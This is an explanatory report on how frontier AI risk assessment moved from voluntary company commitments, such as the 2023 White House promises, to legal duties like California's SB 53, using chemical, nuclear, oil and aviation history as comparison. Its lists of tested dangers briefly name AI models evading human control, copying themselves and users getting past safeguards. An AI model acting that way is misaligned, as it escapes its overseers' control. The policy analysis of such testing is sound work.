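# Mandatory risk assessment for frontier AI developers and the voluntary commitments that came before it

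## What a risk assessment duty requires

A risk assessment duty legally requires a company to work out how its product could cause severe harm, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and document, publish or submit the result. A company that fails to do so faces a penalty. Aircraft makers and drug companies have worked under such duties for decades, but they are new for AI developers. From 2023, the leading AI companies voluntarily promised to assess the dangers of their most capable models. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have turned parts of those promises into law, and in 2026 Congress is debating a federal duty.

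### Frontier models, their developers and their promises

The voluntary commitments and the laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined them early on as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The word "could" matters because a developer does not know what a model can do until somebody has tested it. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that the definition was too loose for a statute and suggested starting from the amount of computation used in training.

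California's SB 53 (reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, such a model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

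A count of training operations is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the first stage of training took 90 to 99 per cent of the total computation when the EU drafted its AI Act, and tracked ability fairly well. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, such as training one model on the outputs of another, and the legal counts often miss that computation. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. It added that Anthropic has recommended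 a threshold ten times lower since June. A law written to cover the most capable models can therefore miss some of them.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires and no penalty directly enforces. Some are a sentence long. The most detailed are safety frameworks, which are written policies on how a developer will assess and reduce severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

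### The steps of an assessment

Other industries have a settled procedure for assessing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets it out for AI, following ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. Before any testing, the assessor writes down how much risk would be too much, because a company that picks its limit after seeing the results can make any result pass.

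The next step is identification, in which the assessor looks for ways the model could lead to severe harm. The assessor has to trace a path from something the model can do to somebody getting hurt, not just list dangers. In one example from Ziosi and colleagues, a criminal gang with moderate resources uses AI to collect the email addresses of small and medium-sized firms, write malicious software and compose convincing phishing messages. AI reduces the expertise and time these tasks take, and the firms then lose money to ransomware.

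Analysis estimates the risk from each path as some combination of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gangs make 1,000 such attacks a year without AI, that 2 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is $10 million. If the model doubles the number of attacks and lifts the success rate to 3 per cent, the loss becomes $30 million, and the model accounts for $20 million of it. Real assessments rarely produce such an estimate. Developers mostly have model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and the results of red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and look for weaknesses. Turning a test score into a probability of harm takes several assumptions, and for dangers such as loss of control there is no past record to check them against. A clean result also proves little by itself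 because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little time or access.

The assessor next compares the result with the limit. AI companies set their own limits, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The companies usually state their limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Testing a model against such a threshold is easier than testing it against a probability, but the threshold doesn't specify how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place. Ziosi and colleagues also found that company frameworks often lack a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model's abilities or safeguards that fail.

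Last, the developer decides whether to release the model, withhold it, restrict access, add safeguards or wait. If it adds safeguards, it has to assess the risk again, and keep adjusting and reassessing until the risk falls within the limit. New findings after release, such as a user's discovery of a way past the safeguards, also require a new assessment.

### Five duties of rising strength

A law can require much or little of this procedure, and an imaginary case helps show the differences. A developer is about to release a model called Heron, and it has done three things badly. Its safety framework covers biological weapons but not cyberattacks, which Heron is very good at. Its biological tests put Heron safely below the threshold, but Heron would have exceeded it if the testers had provided the web search and software tools that customers will have. The developer also promised in its framework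 to allow two weeks of red-teaming by outsiders before any release, but cut this to three days because a rival was about to launch.

The weakest duty is to publish a plan. Heron's developer complies by posting its framework. Any reader can now see that the framework omits cyberattacks, and journalists or customers may complain, but the omission is lawful. Nobody outside the company learns about the tests or the lost days. In an analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, a California State Assembly committee observed that the bill set no particular standards for the plans and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks.

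If the law also requires the developer to assess risks and disclose the assessment, Heron is still released on schedule, but outsiders learn facts about the model itself. They learn that the biological result was low and, if the disclosure has to describe outside involvement, that the red team had three days. A specialist might ask about the tools, and the published account may not include the answer if the law requires little detail. SB 53 requires only summaries.

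A duty to follow one's own plan makes the shortened red-teaming an offence. SB 53 imposes this duty with the words "implement, comply with". The other two faults are still not offences, because the developer never promised to cover cyberattacks or to test with tools. The duty discourages precise promises, because a prosecutor can use them against the company, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less, or more vaguely. A developer may also rewrite its plan, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

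Suppose instead that the plan must meet a standard of adequacy set by someone other than the developer. The law can then address all the faults in Heron's assessment, provided the standard requires assessments to cover cyberattacks and testers to have the same tools that users will have. It is hard to decide how detailed the standard should be. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) examines how specific requirements should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A principle such as "test adequately" lets the developer argue that Heron's tests were good enough. A rule that names the tools is harder to dispute but goes out of date sooner. Either way, the developer is the first to judge its own compliance, and Heron may have a million users before an official reviews the assessment.

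The strongest duty is to obtain an outside judgment before going ahead. An independent tester gives Heron the tools and finds both dangerous abilities, so the developer delays the release. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval scheme for AI, modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. But approval before release would miss abilities that nobody thought to test for, or that users draw out of Heron six months later. It would also miss anything Heron did inside the company before the approval, and developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. The scheme in *Certified Safe* therefore runs from early development until after deployment.

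### Five jobs, and who holds them

Each of these duties involves five jobs: setting the standard, assessing the model, checking the assessment, deciding whether to go ahead, and punishing failure. Under a voluntary commitment, the developer sets the standard, assesses the model, and decides whether to go ahead. It also chooses whether to invite an outside check, and nobody can fine it for breaking the commitment. Developers may still face some punishment through bad publicity or the courts. A judge in a negligence case may consider what careful companies in the industry usually do, and a widely kept commitment helps to show that.

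SB 53 lets the state punish developers through civil penalties but leaves most other responsibilities to the developers themselves. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to hire any. Bengio and colleagues describe this gap in general terms, noting that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

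Testing a model is different from deciding whether it can be released, though debates about "mandatory testing" often confuse the two. The difference can determine whether a law has any force. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), examined a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that now tests models by agreement with developers, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, however, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Whether a model was evaluated before release could therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff.

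In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei proposes a different division of work, in which a qualified third party tests models for four kinds of danger and the government can block their release. The essay leaves open whether the tester should be an agency or a private body that government authorises and inspects. Other proposals call such a private body an independent verification organization, or IVO. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government assessor might start sooner than a private industry that does not yet exist, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

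### What promises do for law

According to what can be called the precursor argument, the companies' promises helped bring about the legal duties because voluntary practice comes first, proves workable, and then becomes the content of law. The forecaster Peter Wildeford made this argument in February 2025 in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Good rules are hard to write for dangers that nobody understands well, and a trial run by willing companies shows what works before the law makes it compulsory. Amodei similarly says he backed only disclosure laws at first because detailed rules drawn up in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. The argument depends on four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

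Voluntary commitments work only if they change what developers do. A company may promise to continue an existing practice, so judging a promise's effect requires knowing what the company would have done without it, which outsiders seldom know. Companies can also withdraw their promises. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. The withdrawal shows that the pledge was only weakly binding by then, but not whether it restrained Google in the years between.

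Developers' practices must also be worth copying, since a practice can spread through an industry just because it is cheap. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. But someone had to try things first, and in 2023 regulators had little AI-specific practice of their own to offer.

For voluntary practice to shape the law, lawmakers have to copy it. In SB 53, the legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" writing and publishing frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently and fully enough to protect the public. This is direct evidence that one state borrowed from company practice. Similarity alone would be weaker evidence, since companies and legislatures can both draw on the same older standards.

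Finally, the law has to add what the voluntary commitments lacked. It could impose penalties, bind companies that never made a commitment, and stop the others from abandoning theirs when they become burdensome. Wildeford describes that last problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the developers might prefer a careful pace, but each fears losing ground to one that cuts corners. A statute that only restated what the leading developers already did, with no one to enforce it, would not resolve this dilemma.

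The rival view is that voluntary commitments delay legislation or weaken it. Legislators who see companies publishing frameworks may conclude that they can wait. On this view, when they do act, they require only what companies already do, because that is the most industry will accept without a fight. This goes further than saying that voluntary commitments are not enough. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step and still wanted government to enforce standards. Someone who accepts the precursor argument can fully agree with them.

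*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and companies' own commitments. It found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. This could mean that voluntary commitments were codified as they should be, or that they limited what the law could require. To tell which, we would need to know whether legislators cited the commitments as a reason to wait, which provisions were dropped from the drafts and at whose request, and whether the laws grew stricter after they passed. Wildeford's own example is aviation, where he says airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and federal rules later built on them, though he adds that aviation had decades to do this.

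## How voluntary safety practice became law in other hazardous industries

In aviation, Wildeford's example, and several other hazardous industries, companies' own safety practices have existed alongside legal duties for decades. The histories of chemicals, nuclear power and offshore oil give the precursor argument mixed support. Governments made some industry practices compulsory, but usually after a disaster, and the US oil industry used its voluntary standards to delay a stronger rule for years.

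### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The following year Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, and American companies adopted it in 1989 through their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the failings of others. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations police their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

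The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association did not require an outside check, and in the programme's first decade it never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

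In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used federal reports of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but members owned about a third of the plants. Because some chemicals are more dangerous than others, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions for each year from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

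Members started out dirtier than comparable firms, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. After adjusting for size and other differences, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points once the programme began, while the members' rate rose by about 2. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Because members' pollution also fell, someone who looked only at them might have credited the code.

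The study's evidence that members did no better than non-members is stronger than its evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the members' slower improvement relative to their sector was no longer statistically significant, though that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme might also have helped by drawing public attention to firms outside it. King and Lenox's own explanation is that membership made careless companies look careful, and no penalty kept them out.

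The industry later tightened the programme. Replying to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said that a modernised management system had replaced the codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and need impartial checks on compliance.

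Meanwhile, the government legally required chemical companies to assess their risks. In 1990 Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, to write rules to prevent chemical accidents, and OSHA issued them in 1992. Firms that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, and audit their compliance every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a similar rule in 1996 to protect people living nearby. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) presents these rules as a response to Bhopal and does not mention Responsible Care. The industry's codes covered process safety before the law did, but that doesn't show that Congress or OSHA copied them.

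### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended strict government standards, but said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence" because meeting a regulation does not guarantee safety. That year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

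Unlike the association behind Responsible Care, INPO sent in inspectors. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in January 2011, while looking for a model for the oil industry. Every two years, a team of about 20, most of them on loan from the nuclear industry, spent two weeks at each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. Their evaluation included how the staff performed in simulator exercises. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the heads of all 26 utilities and revealed every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. Plants with the best grades also paid less for insurance.

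The utilities had another reason to listen to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. INPO kept its grades confidential but told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy the inspectors, and the NRC ordered a shutdown. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart the plant, INPO convened a panel that condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

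Rees judged INPO a success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. King and Lenox draw on Rees's work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer companies to watch, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete hard, and no American agency licenses them.

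The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Nuclear plants had fewer emergency shutdowns and exposed workers to less radiation than in the 1980s, but every utility was a member, so nobody could compare members with non-members, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lax and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring operators to do anything. If the NRC was that weak, INPO's influence may have owed more to the utilities' fear of another accident than Rees's explanation suggests.

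### North Sea oil

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform operated by Occidental in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform regularly and successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of the faults it found. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. The energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen had found senior managers were too easily satisfied that the platform was safe (Hansard, 1990). Cullen also found that the inspection system had put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

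Cullen's remedy was the safety case, a document in which the operator identifies an installation's major hazards and shows how it will control them. The first of his 106 recommendations, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulation should require operators to submit one for each installation. HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* describes a duty to submit it "for acceptance", so the regulator has to judge whether the operator's assessment is good enough.

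Cullen also wanted a different regulator. The Department of Energy oversaw both oil production and safety, which some saw as a conflict of interest, as Energy Voice notes. In 1980 ministers had accepted a government committee's majority view that safety should stay with the department. Ten years later Cullen reached the opposite conclusion, also only "on balance", as an MP pointed out in a December debate in Hansard (1990). Responsibility for offshore safety went to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. Cullen had recommended a separate offshore division with its own specialist inspectors, according to Barrell (1992). Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990) reported that operators hoped for a prompt transfer. The safety case regulations followed in 1992, and operators finished implementing them in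 November 1995.

The legal duty then encouraged voluntary practice elsewhere. Shell began preparing safety cases for its American rigs, where no law required them. But the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the US industry's technical standards and was its main lobbyist, opposed making such systems compulsory. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the institute published a recommended practice for safety management in 1993, then urged the regulator for years to rely on voluntary practices like it. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The government imposed a mandatory system only in autumn 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and the new rule incorporated the institute's 1993 document.

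Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in US waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that a company's own policies alone do not determine how safe its rigs are, but the comparison can't separate the effect of safety cases from other regional differences.

### Ordering companies to plan

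OSHA's chemical rules and the safety case duty are examples of what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. The law requires a company to study its hazards and plan how to control them, but leaves the method to the company. A regulator could instead require particular equipment, which works when firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, or limit the harm itself, which works when the harm is easy to measure. Neither approach suits chemical accidents, because plants differ greatly and serious accidents are too rare for a regulator to track a plant's safety by counting them. Frontier AI presents similar difficulties, and SB 53 is a management-based law.

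How much such a law has to enforce depends on what companies would do without it. A firm will plan voluntarily if it expects the benefits to exceed the cost of planning. Sometimes a firm sees no point in planning but would find profitable improvements if it did, so the law only has to require it to plan. Massachusetts, for example, requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think that safety more often costs the firm more than it saves, in which case the law has to enforce both the planning and the action.

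Enforcing only the action can backfire, as an example adapted from Coglianese and Lazer shows. Suppose a safety study has a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that would save the company $1 million. The study is then worth $100,000 to the company, before its cost. Now suppose it also has a 10 per cent chance of finding a hazard that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million to fix. The expected value becomes:

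0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The company would now be better off not doing the study. A law that holds companies to their own plans therefore also needs to make them search for hazards and let the regulator see how they searched.

Food safety shows how planning can turn into paperwork. In the late 1990s, US regulators required meat and fish processors to identify and control the points where food could become contaminated. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year. In about half of its inspections, the production line it had chosen to examine was not running, so inspectors could only read the records. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant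 violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses.

Even so, Salmonella contamination in the meat and poultry that the department sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. Other changes may have contributed, but the drop suggests that even badly policed planning can do some good. The evidence from the chemical industry is harder to interpret. Damage claims fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA did not issue its rule until halfway through that period.

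Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may treat planning as a formality if they have no incentive to take it seriously. Companies may also leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to notice and that would be expensive to fix. More detailed rules make poor plans easier to spot, but take away the flexibility that justified this kind of law. Regulators can use private auditors to extend their oversight, but an auditor whom the company pays has a reason to be lenient, so regulators have to monitor the auditors too.

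### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each new type of aircraft, but it delegates some of the checks to engineers employed by the manufacturers. In 2011, the Deepwater Horizon commission praised this as a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts. It noted that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much. By 2011, the FAA had also given Boeing more control by letting it select and manage the employees who acted for the agency.

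Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee reported that in a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions.

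Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The act also required the FAA to mandate safety management systems at aircraft manufacturers, which the agency had previously encouraged them to adopt voluntarily. This requirement fits the precursor argument well, although Congress imposed it only after two crashes.

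### When voluntary practice helped and when it hindered

| Industry | Who wrote the practice | Who checked it | What prompted change | Who oversees the legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals | Trade association | Companies themselves, at first | Bhopal, 1984 | OSHA and the EPA |
| US nuclear power | INPO, for the utilities | INPO's inspectors | Three Mile Island, 1979 | The NRC, as before; INPO stayed private |
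| North Sea oil | Each operator, within government rules | Department of Energy | Piper Alpha, 1988 | HSE, which must accept each safety case |
| US aircraft certification | Manufacturers, within FAA rules | The FAA and manufacturers' employees acting for it | 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | The FAA, with more control over those employees |

Voluntary practice worked best when an expert could inspect each company and a regulator could act on the findings. INPO matched industry salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected, and at Peach Bottom the NRC had the power to shut the plant. Responsible Care at first had no outside inspectors. Its trade association could threaten to expel members, but antitrust law often limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

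Governments can also save some of the work of writing a law by using industry standards. The American Petroleum Institute's 1993 document served this purpose in 2010, after the institute had argued for years that voluntary practice made a legal requirement unnecessary. The commission concluded that the oil industry needed a separate safety body, because an organisation that lobbied against regulation could not credibly police its members.

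Voluntary commitments were most dangerous when officials treated them as a reason not to regulate. American electric utilities opposed regulation of coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan for managing it instead. The Environmental Protection Agency delayed regulation, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, began a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Banks such as Bear Stearns failed to assess how a sharp fall in house prices would affect them, and in 2008 the commission's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

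## The White House commitments of 2023 and how far companies kept them

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that made part of the promises compulsory for developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the promises stayed in place.

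### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, partly with outside experts, and to share information about dangers with one another and with governments. For security, they promised to guard their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. For trust, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests, study societal risks such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

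The red-teaming promise comes closest to a risk assessment. It applies to every major public release of a covered model, and the companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- whether the model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use;
- whether it can help find and exploit weaknesses in software;
- what it can do with tools, including controlling physical systems;
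- whether it can copy itself;
- societal risks, such as discrimination.

The red-teaming commitment covers the search for dangers and some of the testing, but not the rest of an assessment. The companies didn't say how much danger would be too much, or what they would do if a red team found it. The document's introduction includes a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but none of the eight commitments makes safety a condition of release. A developer could learn that its model helps novices make a pathogen, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise to test. Companies first promised to set limits in the Seoul commitments of May 2024.

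From the start, the companies and the White House described the commitments as a temporary measure that would precede binding regulation. The companies said they intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. When the second group of companies signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

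The law firm Proskauer's *Busy Week in AI* (2023) pointed out that the commitments had no enforcement mechanism, though the Federal Trade Commission might investigate a company that falsely claimed to be keeping them. Bad publicity could also hurt a company that broke its commitments, but only if somebody noticed, and the White House set up no system for monitoring the companies.

### Which models the promises covered

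The July 2023 commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they covered no model already on sale. The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that this threshold excluded any system no more capable than GPT-4 and, apparently, more specialised systems.

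The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. If a company's best model scored 60 on a scale where GPT-4 scores 100, and its next model scored 75, only the September definition would cover the new model. The change mattered because several of the new signatories were not competing to build the most powerful model, and the July wording would have required almost nothing of them.

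For most companies the September definition is wider, since a model that outperforms the whole industry's usually outperforms its maker's previous best too. The exception is a company that has a stronger unreleased model. It could release a weaker model that still outperformed every rival's, and the September definition would not cover it. Neither text specifies whether "current" means the date of signing or the date of each release.

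The September text also loosened the testing promise. Companies now had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a firm that sells image-editing tools, which has little reason to test for self-replication. But a developer of general-purpose models may not know which capabilities are relevant until it has tested for them.

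### How 16 companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the signatories had done by the end of 2024. It broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, which were yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording. For example, one sentence about societal risk became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

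For each of the 480 combinations of company and question, the researchers looked for evidence in the company's own public documents and ignored leaks and press reports. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every combination separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team then discussed the rest, and attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

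The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41.

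| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Researching societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

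The study gives two figures for the protection of model weights, and on either one it is the lowest-scoring commitment. The abstract gives 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. The detailed results give 23 per cent because Palantir receives full marks there but zero in the introduction.

The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading, because companies that made no audio or image models received all four points automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average would be about 47 per cent.

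The scores most relevant to risk assessment were low. Seven companies showed that they red-teamed their models internally, and eight showed that they used outside red-teamers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all the listed dangers. Five companies published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their models.

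### What a score based on disclosure can show

A company with a zero in this study may still have kept its promise without publishing anything about it, since only the commitment on public reporting required publication. Secrecy is easiest to defend for model weights, because details of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so Wang and colleagues think that others could disclose more without weakening their security. A zero may also mean that a promise hardly applied, as with the protection of weights at a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

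A point doesn't prove that a company did the work well, because on a yes-or-no question a month of expert red-teaming earns the same credit as an afternoon of it. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

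The companies' own accounts are no more reliable. Salesforce said its reward programme for people who find security flaws showed that it had kept the commitment on outside reporting, but it did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, though it already reported that information under a different commitment.

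The study also can't show that the promises changed companies' behaviour. Unlike King and Lenox in their study of Responsible Care, Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the promises and none for companies that hadn't signed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. According to Proskauer's summary, the White House said in its announcement that the commitments reflected current safety practices.

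The precursor argument may not depend much on whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, because a law can also copy good practice that companies adopted for their own reasons. But lawmakers need to know what the practice is and whether it works, and the commitments produced little of that information. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as keeping a promise, match each promise to the company's role in the industry, and let the public verify the result. A signatory could report after six months which actions it had taken and which of those it would not have taken without the commitment. Anthropic already publishes a page that matches its actions to each of its commitments.

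### The first federal duty

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", defined as models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California later used in SB 53. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

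Developers had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and how their models had performed in red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance on that testing. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Four of the five areas in the companies' promise, all except societal risks, thus reappeared in some form in a legal duty.

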